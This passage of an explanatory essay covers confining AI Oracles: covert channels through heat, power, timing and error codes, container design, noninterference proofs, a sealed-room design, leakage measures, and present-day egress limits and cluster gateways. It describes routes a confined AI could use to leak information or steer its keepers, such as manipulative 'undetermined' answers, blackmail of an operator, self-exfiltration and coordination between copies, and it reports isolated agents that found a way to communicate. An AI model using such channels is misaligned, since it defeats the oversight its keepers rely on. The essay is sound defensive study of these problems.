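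A processor also uses more electricity when it works harder, which matters if someone can measure the supply. A battery inside the enclosure keeps the supply out of reach. Alternatively, extra equipment can draw more power when the Oracle draws less, so that the total stays constant. Nearly all of a computer's electricity ends up as heat, so a constant total also keeps the heat output constant. Fixing only the fan speed works less well, because it keeps the fan's noise constant but lets the machine's temperature vary with its workload.

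Heat is a slow channel, but it can still carry more information than an Oracle's permitted answers. Suppose a thermometer outside the machine can distinguish four temperatures, and the machine needs ten minutes to change from one to another. The temperature can then convey up to two bits every ten minutes, or 12 bits an hour, while an Oracle that answers one yes-or-no question an hour is meant to convey only one. Insulation and distance reduce the rate at which heat can carry information.

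A constant power draw does not remove sound and radio emissions, because they depend on which operations the machine performs as well as on its total power. A vacuum blocks sound except where something solid crosses the gap. A Faraday cage, an enclosure made of conducting material, blocks radio waves in the frequency range it was designed for. According to *The AGI Containment Problem*, the technology for suppressing revealing radio emissions exists but is used mainly by the military. *Side-channels* recommends physical distance as the best defence, though a far from perfect one.

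How much an Oracle can leak through error messages depends on what its keepers allow the messages to contain. If it can trigger any of 256 error codes, its choice of code can convey eight bits. A crash report that includes one megabyte of the Oracle's memory can convey eight million bits. As with missed deadlines, the remedy is to display "no" whatever went wrong and to restart the machine at a scheduled time instead of right after the crash.

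### Requirements for a container

*The AGI Containment Problem* sets six requirements for a container, meaning the software around an AI that lets researchers test it safely:

- The container closes unintended channels. Besides radio interference, these include deleted files that remain on a disk and data that persist from one test to the next.
- The AI has no direct control over logs or debugging information, so programmers see the computation that actually took place.
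- Automatic checks, or tripwires, can shut the AI down. The AI can neither remove them nor inspect them in detail.
- The same inputs always reproduce the same run.
- A reset restores the hardware completely, so the AI can never rewrite firmware, the software stored inside hardware components.
- Experiments that run at the same time or on the same hardware cannot signal to one another.

Disconnecting the machine from every network, known as air-gapping, helps with unintended channels but does not protect the logs or the hardware. It can also fail, because developers may connect the machine to something to get around a technical problem. In 2016, no available software met all six requirements. A year later, Babcock and colleagues reported that a critical vulnerability had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualization product they examined. They recommend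 combining several dissimilar mechanisms, so that a flaw in one does not compromise the whole container.

The requirement for honest logs conflicts with the aim of letting little information out. An accurate log records whatever the AI chose to compute, including any message it composed. *The AGI Containment Problem*, by Babcock and colleagues, advises developers to handle even logs and performance figures with great care once an AI is above some level of intelligence. It adds that tripwires may have to withhold the details of what set them off. A tripwire that reports only whether it went off conveys at most one bit. If it also names one of 15 causes, there are 16 possible reports, which can convey up to four bits. Keepers who want to investigate a failure therefore have to decide in advance how much they are willing to read.

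### Listing what programs share

Designers have to find unintended channels before they can close them. Lampson doubted that anyone could list them all, but Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, published in 1983, at least makes the search systematic. The analyst lists every resource that programs share and every operation the programs can perform. For each pair, the analyst marks M if the operation can modify the resource and R if the operation's result depends on the resource.

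Suppose an Oracle shares a machine with a maintenance program. The Oracle can submit answers, and both programs can save files. If the disk is too full, the save fails and the system adds one to an error counter. Outsiders can see the released answer and a status page that shows the counter.

| Resource | Submit answer | Save file | Release answer | Show status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer slot | M | | R | |
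| Free disk space | | R, M | | |
| Error counter | | R, M | | R |

The answer slot is the legitimate channel. The error counter is a covert one, because the Oracle can change it by saving files and outsiders can read it. Free disk space looks safe, since outsiders cannot read it directly.

Kemmerer's method also covers indirect reads. If an operation reads one resource and modifies another, anyone who reads the second may learn something about the first. For example, saving a file reads the free disk space and can change the error counter, which "Show status" reads, so the analyst adds an R for free disk space under "Show status". The analyst repeats this step until no new marks appear.

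The added mark changes what the designer has to repair. If the designer only stops counting the Oracle's own failed attempts to save, the Oracle can still fill the disk and make the maintenance program's attempts fail, and those failures are still counted. The designer also has to give each program a fixed share of the disk, so that neither can affect the other's free space.

A mark in the matrix shows that a channel is possible, but not how fast it is or whether anyone could use it, so the analyst has to examine each possible channel separately. The matrix also covers only the resources somebody has listed, so it will omit a cooling fan, for example, if the analyst doesn't think to include it.

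### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a more general test in 1982. In the words of Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, one party is noninterfering with another if none of its actions "can influence subsequent outputs seen by" the other. To apply the test, take any sequence of actions and delete those of the party that must not interfere. The observer should see the same output either way. In Rushby's notation, the condition is

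test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)

Here α is the sequence of actions, a is the action by which the observer looks at the system, and dom(a) is the observer. The function purge deletes the forbidden party's actions, and test gives the output the observer sees.

In one example, an Oracle and a visitor each have a button, and the visitor also has a display. In one version of the system, both buttons add one to the same counter, which the display shows. If the visitor presses, then the Oracle, then the visitor again, the display shows 3. Without the Oracle's press it would show 2, so this system lacks noninterference. In another version, each button has its own counter and the display shows only the visitor's. It shows 2 whether or not the Oracle presses.

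A single sequence can show that a system fails, but proving that it passes means covering every possible sequence. Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem reduces that proof to checks on single steps. The system with separate counters passes because the display depends only on the visitor's counter, the Oracle's button never changes that counter, and each action has the same effect on it whatever the Oracle's counter contains.

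Young notes in the lecture slides *Non-Interference II* that a policy like this has no rules about who may read or write which objects. That makes it well suited to catching leaks such as the one in Millen's story about the disk quota. Nobody has to classify free disk space as data, because the system fails the test if a secret program's use of the disk changes anything the observer sees. But designers still have to specify what the observer can see. If their model gives the observer no clock or thermometer, a system can pass the test and still leak through time or heat.

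An Oracle that interfered with nobody would be useless, since its keepers could not see its answer. Rushby considers policies under which one party may influence another only through a specified intermediary. In his example, messages may reach the network only through an encryption unit, except for their address headers, which take a separate bypass. For an Oracle, the intermediary would be the release device. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediaries must do is a separate problem, so the designer would still have to prove that the release device passes on only one of two words at the fixed time.

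Policies of this kind are easy to get wrong. Goguen and Meseguer's first way of expressing them was incorrect, and Rushby argues that a later unwinding theorem by Haigh and Young is incorrect too. He used a computer to check the proof of his own version.

### What the seL4 proof covers

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved a form of noninterference for the seL4 kernel. The machine-checked proof applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. It assumes that all programs running on the kernel are malicious, cooperate with each other, and know the code and configuration of the entire system. The work took about 51 person-months, on top of some 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the code meets its specification.

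The proof uncovered channels that surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program could give up its own reference and find out whether another program still held one. Murray and colleagues dealt with this by requiring a spare reference that no program can reach, so no program ever holds the last one.

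The proof covers storage channels but not timing channels. A program can overrun its share of processor time by making a request to the kernel just before its turn ends, and programs can affect one another through shared caches. *Time Protection* (2018) describes defences against such hardware timing channels. These defences were still being verified in 2025, when Liang contributed to that work in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*.

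The model also leaves out other physical effects, such as heat, sound and power use. Murray and colleagues assume that programs get information only from processor registers and from memory they have permission to read, and that they cannot communicate through external devices. Even an extra register on a new processor could carry information between programs if the kernel failed to clear it. In *What the Proofs Assume*, seL4's developers acknowledge that the hardware model does not capture every channel and that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

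So far, the proofs seem reliable within those limits. seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since they completed the correctness proof in 2009. In that time, they have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the code that starts the system, and in their assumptions about compilers and hardware.

The 2013 proof would be hard to apply to an Oracle's own machine. It covers a single processor and assumes that devices do not access memory directly, but the graphics processors that run large AI systems normally do. *The AGI Containment Problem* also warns that graphics processors have very complex firmware and lack the protections of ordinary processors. A verified kernel is better suited to the release device, which needs no graphics processor and does much simpler work.

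### A sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) deal with physical channels by sealing the AI in a room with its human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and the AI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. Its reward is episodic, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design. The episode's rewards are final by the time the AI can affect the outside world, so it should have no reason to seek power there.

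In the detailed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage. The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but cannot touch the hardware. He types by blocking laser beams that pass through the glass. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider his job much safer than a coal miner's and think a nation or a large company could afford the construction.

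They argue that the operator could send out no more than some chosen number of bits, X, during an episode. The argument rests on three physical assumptions:

- Information can cross space only through waves in matter, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with only his body and clothes.
- He cannot control his emission of any particles with mass that pass through glass.

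The solid support that holds up the glass box is the hardest part to isolate, because sound and heat can travel along it. Cohen and colleagues propose weakening any vibration and masking what remains with random noise, but they don't solve the engineering. They also consider that a detector outside could, in principle, locate the operator from the neutrinos his body blocks, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

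The list of ways to send information comes from present-day physics, which a superintelligent AI might understand better than its keepers do. No design can therefore rule out an unknown channel. A design's defenders can claim at most that such a channel is very unlikely to exist, and even less likely to be usable by a person or a computer with a limited supply of energy.

A more practical weakness is that the operator eventually leaves the room and remembers what he has read. The room limits what gets out during an episode but, unlike a yes-or-no Oracle, doesn't limit what the operator learns. An AI that cared about the outside world could use him to carry messages out, so safety depends on the AI caring only about the current episode.

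Even an AI with that goal has to learn how its world works, and it might come to a dangerous belief, such as that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds and that it could get the operator to have someone change that number after the operator leaves. To discourage such beliefs, the algorithm gives each model of the world a starting weight proportional to βˡ, where l is the amount of memory the model needs to predict events within an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more memory cells than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other model's weight.

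Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than a correct model that leaves them out. Under this assumption, they prove that the AI will eventually use only harmless models, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. They do not prove how many episodes this takes. For the episodes before then, they offer only informal arguments, as does the follow-up paper *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). They expect the AI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Nobody could run the algorithm in practice, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over.

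Cohen and colleagues also discuss blackmail, since the AI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the AI can act outside only through the operator, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. This works only if he recognizes what the AI wants him to do, and they acknowledge that he might unknowingly act as its agent.

### Does undecidability rule out a box?

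In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle. Their theorem is that the "harming problem" is undecidable, meaning no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm humans.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide in every case whether another program will eventually stop. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops. A perfect harm-checker could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

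The theorem is correct, but its relevance to an Oracle depends on what "containment" means. Alfonseca and colleagues define it as a control strategy that lets a program run if and only if it will not harm humans. Keepers who care mainly about safety do not need to let every harmless program run. They can refuse to connect any untrusted program to the internet, a rule that fails the paper's definition only because it also holds back many harmless programs.

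Engineers have to verify only the release device, which is simple and does not have to predict anything about the program behind it. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but they dismiss it for superintelligence because a useful superintelligent machine would be a general-purpose program with the state of the world as its input. Their objection is a reason not to expect a proof about the Oracle, but it does not apply to the device.

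The proof also assumes that the program can perform an operation called HarmHumans(). A program whose only output is one wire has no such operation, unless displaying "yes" or "no" is itself harmful. The proof itself relies on a form of confinement. It treats running T as harmless because a Turing machine, the idealized computer in Turing's result, "is isolated from the external world". Whether engineers can isolate a real computer that well depends on physics and hardware, so computability theory cannot settle it.

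The theorem matters for keepers who want to test an AI in a box and then release it, because no general procedure can correctly sort every possible AI into harmful and harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any practical test will have some error rate, however small. A release device also cannot determine whether the "yes" it displays will lead someone to do something disastrous.

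## Does a limit on leaked bits limit the harm?

Anyone who limits how many bits an Oracle can release assumes that a smaller leak does less damage. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* states that "covert channels with low bandwidths represent a lower threat" than fast ones. The limits it gave to builders of secure computers depend on this assumption.

Limiting the leaked bits limits the harm when the harm is spread over many bits. Someone who steals 18 of Gligor's 10,000 satellite images has learned little about the rest. Some secrets are safer still, because the parts are useless without the whole. A thief usually can't run a program with only 1% of its code, or a large AI model with only 1% of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

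A 64-bit encryption key has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and each leaked bit halves the number left to try. After 32 bits, about 4.3 billion remain, which a computer can search quickly. Half the key is nearly as useful to an attacker as all of it, so a limit has to stay well below 64 bits to protect the key. Other secrets are much shorter. One bit is enough to reveal whether a company is about to go bankrupt, and an Oracle's keepers let out one bit with every yes-or-no answer.

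### A channel with no capacity can still deliver a message

Capacity is a long-run average, so it is a poor measure of how well a channel carries short messages. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) illustrates this with a noiseless channel that gets slower with every use. The first bit takes one tick, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick. This rate falls towards zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero, but the channel can still send four bits without error in 15 ticks.

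If a tick lasts one second, ten bits take 17 minutes, 20 bits take 12 days and 30 bits take 34 years. Stealing a database this way would take too long, but a four-digit PIN, which needs 14 bits, would leak in about four and a half hours. Their other example, a channel that transmits 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards, also has zero capacity.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed judging a channel by a "small message criterion" as well as by its capacity. The system's owners use three numbers to define what short leak they will tolerate: the message's length in bits, the time it takes to arrive, and its fidelity on arrival, as a percentage. Time matters because a ten-bit secret may be worthless by next week, and fidelity matters because a garbled message may no longer be a threat. The owners can tighten the limits for more sensitive information. Moskowitz and Kang did not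 suggest any values.

They offered their own device, the pump, which is designed to resist short messages. It passes data from a less secret program to a more secret one. The more secret program could signal back by delaying its acknowledgements, so the pump sends the acknowledgements itself, after a random delay based partly on that program's recent average response time. One slow response has little effect on the average, so even a very short message is hard to send quickly.

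Keepers can apply the criterion to an Oracle's covert channels, but not to its answers. They want the Oracle to send a one-bit message on time and without error, so a criterion strict enough to forbid such messages would prevent them from using the Oracle at all. They need another way to tell which one-bit messages they can safely allow.

### What a bit is worth to an adversary

Researchers in a field called quantitative information flow can measure a leak by how much it helps an adversary. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, describe what the adversary wants with a gain function g(w, x), the value to him of making guess w when the secret is x. If the secret is x with probability p(x), an adversary who has seen nothing can expect to gain

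V = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

Before a leak, he makes the guess with the highest average gain. After a leak, he makes the best guess for each message he might receive, and the new V is his average gain over those messages. The value of the leak is the change in V.

Suppose a shipment worth $10 million is equally likely to be in either of two warehouses, and a thief has time to raid only one. A leak might tell him which warehouse holds the shipment, or it might tell him whether the delivery truck's number is odd or even, which has nothing to do with the shipment's location. Each fact is as uncertain as a coin toss, so each has an entropy of one bit. The thief's average gain also depends on how bad a failed raid would be for him. The last column assumes that it would put him in prison, which he would pay $15 million to avoid.

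| What the thief learns | Entropy of the fact | Average gain if failure costs nothing | Average gain if failure costs $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | $5 million | $0 |
| Whether the truck's number is odd or even | 1 bit | $5 million | $0 |
| Which warehouse | 1 bit | $10 million | $10 million |

The zeros in the last column mean the thief stays home. If he raided blind, he would gain $10 million half the time and lose $15 million the other half, for an average loss of $2.5 million.

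If the thief loses nothing by failing, learning the location doubles his expected gain, which is the most a one-bit message can do. Without the message, he could toss a coin and act as if the result were the message. The coin would match the real message half the time, so he can already expect at least half of what he would gain with the leak. By the same reasoning, n bits can multiply an adversary's average gain by at most 2ⁿ. Alvim and colleagues cite a more general form of this rule, which they call the Miracle Theorem. The rule gives the usual assumption some support, because an adversary who had almost no chance of success before a leak of a few bits still has very little afterwards.

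The rule is less reassuring when the adversary already had a good chance of success, since doubling a gain of $5 million costs the victim another $5 million. It also assumes that the adversary loses nothing by guessing wrong. In the last column, a single bit raises his gain from nothing to $10 million because it makes it worthwhile to attempt a crime he would otherwise have avoided.

Alvim and colleagues give an example in which a trivial leak and a serious one have the same number of bits. A thousand users each have a random 10-bit password, and a program reveals one user's password. An adversary who needs the whole list could guess it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ before the leak and 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ after it. If he needs only one password, from any user, his chance rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024, so each counts as a ten-bit leak under a measure based on ratios. But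 the first increase is negligible and the second is about 0.999. Alvim and colleagues therefore developed a measure based on the difference between the values before and after the leak. If the adversary's gains are in money, this difference is what he can expect to earn from the leak, and he can compare it with the cost of the attack.

These measures depend on knowing what the adversary wants, and the value of a fact can change. Someone's favourite dish may be harmless information today but reveal a risk of disease if researchers later link the two. Alvim and colleagues prove that a channel's capacity, in their generalized sense, also limits how much the channel can leak about a linked secret, whatever the link is. Capacity limits are therefore useful even when nobody knows how a receiver would use the information.

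### Strategic confinement

In most such models, the analyst decides beforehand what counts as a valuable leak. In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt considered AI agents that decide this for themselves.

His argument starts from Lampson's bill, which the customer was supposed to write herself. Suppose she can't, because the billing routine is part of an old proprietary program, and she can check only that the amount looks plausible. Her only remaining guarantee of confinement is then a limit on how much information the service can hide in the amount.

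Suppose that the service and its owner can both reason, and that they share much general knowledge. Both can see that the most damaging fact in a customer's financial file is, say, whether she is likely to default on a loan. This makes the fact a Schelling point, a choice they can both settle on without discussion because it stands out. The service then needs to encode only a yes or a no in the bill, and leaking that one bit may do as much harm as leaking the entire file.

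In the warehouse example, suppose the location is one bit in a file of a million bits, and the other bits are worthless to the thief. He faces prison if he fails. A program that leaks ten bits at random will include the location one time in 100,000, so even if the thief always recognizes it, the owner loses $100 on average. A program that chooses which bit to leak costs the owner $10 million by leaking one bit.

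Schroeder de Witt accepts that this can be described as ordinary data compression, with the agents' shared knowledge as the codebook. But he thinks that description leaves out the main point, that the agents decide what to keep according to the damage it will do.

Human enemies can also choose to leak the most damaging fact. The owner in Lampson's problem could have written the service to leak only the customer's likelihood of default, and Gligor was already worrying about 64-bit keys. Schroeder de Witt argues that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer the most damaging fact, but the person who wrote the program does have one. The new danger with reasoning agents is that nobody has to plan the leak in advance. The agents still need a common way to read the signal. An owner who knows that the bill reports the risk of default, but not which amounts mean "yes", learns nothing, so the agents'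 shared expectations have to cover the code as well as the subject.

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would restore the link between leakage and harm:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The two parties have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

It would be hard to show that a learned AI system is not strategic, because nobody has a complete specification of how one behaves. Limiting what two systems have in common is no easier, particularly if they are copies of the same model. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably settled on the same conventions in coordination games, and he concedes that it is unclear what tools could control what AI agents treat as common knowledge.

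Reducing the channel's capacity works well when the harm is spread over many bits. Protecting a single fact requires an extremely tight limit. For example, a diagnosis that applies to one person in a thousand has an entropy of only 0.011 bits.

Even a capacity below the fact's entropy may not be low enough to prevent harm. Suppose the thief's informant can send one message about the warehouse, over a channel that randomly reverses some messages. If the channel's capacity is half a bit, the message is right 89% of the time. The raid is profitable whenever the message is right more than 60% of the time, so the owner would have to reduce the capacity to about 0.03 bits to deter the thief. Schroeder de Witt's stricter requirement elsewhere in the same note, that the channel must carry almost no information about the fact, fits this case better.

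More capable AI could also help the defenders. Schroeder de Witt replies that it would mainly improve their monitoring and their ability to reduce channel capacity, and he doubts that these measures limit harm. His reply is plausible, but he reports no measurements of harm to support it.

### Who would receive the signal?

The owner in Schroeder de Witt's argument is already outside and free to act on what it learns. A confined Oracle may have no such partner. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that exploiting a covert channel may require two Trojan horses, which are untrusted programs that a malicious user has slipped into the system. One sends secret data through the channel, and the other reconstructs the data for a user who is not cleared to see it. The second program is unnecessary if the first can send a signal that the user can understand.

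If another copy of the Oracle is running outside, the argument for strategic confinement applies almost unchanged. The two copies have the same training, so the same facts and codes are likely to stand out to both. But having an untrusted copy loose is a bigger problem than a covert channel. A later run of the Oracle could also understand an earlier run's signal, but that run is confined too, so what it learns does no harm outside unless it affects something that gets out.

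Often the only receivers would be the keepers, who are not looking for a hidden fact and would probably not notice one. Their question determines what "yes" means to them, so the Oracle cannot choose which fact to report, as Schroeder de Witt's agents do. It can only choose whether to answer truthfully. The damage a false one-bit answer can do depends on the question. A wrong answer about tomorrow's rain might do little harm, while a wrong answer about whether a vaccine is safe could kill people.

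Schroeder de Witt's main conclusion, that designers have to examine outcomes as well as communication, still applies to a lone Oracle. In his view, they have to work out which actions the remaining signals still allow and how bad the worst of them could be. A yes-or-no limit makes this much easier because there are only two answers to consider. Before asking a question, the keepers can write down what they would do after each answer and estimate the harm if that answer is false. Yampolskiy's cancer question would pass, because the worst result is a three-year delay. A series of questions is harder to examine, since even ten answers can form 1,024 patterns.

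### Harm from the permitted answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in their 2012 survey that an Oracle could steer research by repeatedly answering "undetermined". Suppose the keepers ask whether each of eight lines of research is promising, and three are equally good. An honest and well-informed Oracle would say "yes" to all three. One with its own plans could say "yes" to the one it prefers and "undetermined" to the other two, and the keepers would probably fund the first. Choosing one of three takes only log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits over the whole series of questions.

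Audits are a poor defence against this, because a neglected line's later success does not prove that the Oracle knew it would succeed. As the same survey suggests, the keepers could include questions whose answers they already know and see how often the Oracle answers "undetermined". They could also forbid that answer if they accepted that an honest Oracle would sometimes have to guess. To get a promising line neglected, the Oracle would then have to call it unpromising, which an audit could expose.

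An answer can also do harm by making itself come true. Suppose the keepers ask the Oracle whether a bank will fail this month, and publish the answer. If they publish "yes", frightened customers withdraw their money and the bank has a 95% chance of failing. If they publish "no", the customers stay calm and the chance is 5%. Either answer is right 95% of the time, so the Oracle's record looks equally good either way. If a failure costs $1 billion, answering "yes" instead of "no" raises the expected loss by $900 million.

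Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a counterfactual Oracle that earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer, so it would predict what happens if the keepers publish nothing. If the bank would then have a 10% chance of failing, the best answer is "no".

With this remedy, the keepers must not ask a second Oracle the same question when the system hides an answer. Otherwise, the first Oracle could anticipate the second question, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second Oracle's prediction. Grading the hidden answers can also take work. If the keepers ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody has to test the treatment whenever the system hides the answer.

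The counterfactual Oracle has no incentive to start a run on the bank, but its answer can still start one. If the bank has a 60% chance of failing when nobody publishes an answer, the Oracle's best answer is "yes", and publishing it raises the chance to 95%. That increase of 35 percentage points adds $350 million to the expected loss, even though the Oracle answered honestly and released only one bit. The keepers could avoid the run by giving the answer only to the bank's regulator, who might be able to prevent the failure.

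## How far do present AI systems use such limits?

The AI systems in use at the end of 2026 are little like the yes-or-no Oracle. They write long texts and computer programs, operate other software and work in teams. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a vocabulary of around 200,000. One token can therefore carry up to about 17.6 bits (log₂ 200,000), and an answer of a thousand tokens up to 17,600 bits. A yes-or-no Oracle that answers once an hour would need about two years to release that much information.

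Isolation is also harder when an AI can run commands and install software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate.

Developers sometimes restrict the size and timing of what leaves their systems, usually to keep thieves from copying a model or eavesdroppers from learning what its users ask. Protecting people from the model's own answers, which was the purpose of the Oracle, is only a minor reason.

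### Keeping the weights in

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. An egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a computer system in a given time, slows such theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Like Lampson's confinement, this guarantee does not depend on predicting the thief's method.

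The AI developer Anthropic adopted egress limits in May 2025. Its report *Activating ASL-3 protections* calls them "preliminary" and lists them among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Because a model's weights are large, copying them out causes unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being noticed. It also reported that, as a side benefit, setting the limits forced it to find out how data left its systems.

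The announcement gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot use it to work out how long a theft would take. In its full report on the new measures, Anthropic said the first version would almost certainly not be perfect. In a later risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic assessed "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out, as one possible route to harm. An egress limit works the same way against self-exfiltration as against theft by a person.

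One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 93 days at one megabit per second and about 250,000 years at one bit per second.

| Rate at which data leave | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 40 gigabytes per second (all the text from a very large AI service) | 25 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 1 bit per second (the Orange Book's limit for most settings) | 250,000 years |
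| 1 bit per hour (an hourly yes-or-no Oracle) | 900 million years |

The figure in the first row comes from a deliberately pessimistic estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It assumes 100,000 graphics processors that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and a service that sends each token in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes. Such a service cannot limit its total traffic to anywhere near one megabit per second, which would carry only 625 wrapped tokens a second for all users combined.

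Most of this traffic is overhead added to the tokens. At 17.6 bits per token, one megabit per second would carry about 57,000 tokens a second without overhead, and ordinary prose can be compressed further. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text is generally easier to compress than weights, so a developer who compresses the text can set a stricter limit without harming its customers.

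*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that thieves can also compress weights considerably, which makes the times in the table upper limits. Compressing one terabyte to a tenth of its size would cut the 93 days to about nine. The paper still considers strict upload limits one of the simplest and most effective defences. It also suggests limiting traffic inside the data centre, for example by separating the machines that hold the weights from those that combine text and images and send them to users.

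*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a layered design that is the closest in this literature to the low-bandwidth Oracle. The most capable model never writes to users. A weaker "gateway" model sends it questions, receives answers of only a few bits, and writes the text that users see. If each exchange released ten bits, a billion exchanges would release 1.25 gigabytes, about 1/800 the size of a one-terabyte model.

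That protects the weights well, but not the short secrets that matter in strategic confinement. Even the one-megabit limit would let one of Gligor's 64-bit keys out in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. In the layered design, the gateway's questions also matter, because a false one-bit answer can mislead the weaker model as it could a person.

### A gateway around a whole cluster

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, describes a more ambitious plan. It is meant for a future in which countries agree to restrict some kinds of AI work and inspectors have to check that a data centre did only what its operator declared. The untrusted sender is therefore the operator, who might run a forbidden computation and smuggle out the result.

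Inspectors would put a gateway device on every data link between the cluster and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of everything that passes through it, a short fingerprint that nobody can use to calculate the original data. The inspectors would keep only the hashes. Later they could pick one, require the operator to produce the matching data, and have a separate facility repeat the computation to check that the result is the same.

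The gateway also removes signals outside the data, which hashing does not catch. An optical fibre is supposed to carry information in the brightness of its light, but a sender could also vary the light's polarization or phase. The gateway removes these variations by reading each packet and sending a fresh one. It holds the packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule, at the highest rate the link allows, much as a release device holds an Oracle's answer.

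Packet headers also have fields that the sender can fill in freely. The choice of port number alone can carry nearly 15 bits per connection. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. Whoever picked the numbers could hide a message in them, so the operator and the inspectors each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

The inspectors' equipment could use the timing of the hashes to send out the operator's trade secrets, so a part of the gateway that the operator controls re-times the hashes too. Passive splitters in the fibre let each side watch the other's equipment without being able to interfere, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

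The operator can still signal through the number and order of packets. If the gateway releases packets in 10-millisecond windows on a 100-gigabit-per-second link, up to 625,000 small packets fit into one window. The choice of how many to send can carry about 19 bits per window, or some 1,900 bits per second. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. The paper proposes fixing both the order and the number of packets per connection, after which the operator could signal only by opening and closing connections.

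Faked breakdowns leak information more slowly. A cluster of 200,000 processors would suffer about 96 real hardware failures a day, and the operator could choose the token at which each one interrupts an answer. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, each choice carries about 13 bits, or roughly 1,250 bits a day in all. The paper treats this as a minor leak, although it is about fifty times the limit for an Oracle that gives one yes-or-no answer an hour.

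The text itself is by far the largest remaining channel. When the inspectors' facility repeats a computation, small numerical differences between machines can change the result, so the check has to allow some mismatches. An operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token within that allowance. At 2,000 tokens per second on each of 200,000 processors, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days.

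If computation were perfectly repeatable, a dishonest operator could no longer use this channel, because changing even one token would make the output fail the check. The check would still miss a message that a dishonest model hid in its own choice of words, because repeating the computation would produce the same words and the hashes would match.

Nobody has yet built the gateway described in the paper. A simulation in Python ran at about 39 megabits per second, although engineers have built devices with similar functions for links of 100 gigabits per second. According to the paper, a demonstration would take a small team a few months, and specialists in computer and physical security should then attack the result. The design does not limit information going into the cluster, and it assumes that guards have ruled out every other way of communicating, including radio, power lines and heat.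 Even then, the paper says that trying to stop every bit from leaking out is probably futile.

### The same prompt, different answers

The inspectors' check has a tolerance because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Services usually add some randomness deliberately when picking each token, but answers can differ even when the service always picks the most probable token.

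*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces most of the remaining variation to other users. A server processes many requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change how the graphics processor divides up its additions, and because of rounding, adding numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Occasionally this changes which token is most probable, and every later token then follows from a different text.

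Thinking Machines asked a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Such a server fails the strict standard of noninterference, because one customer's requests can change what another customer sees.

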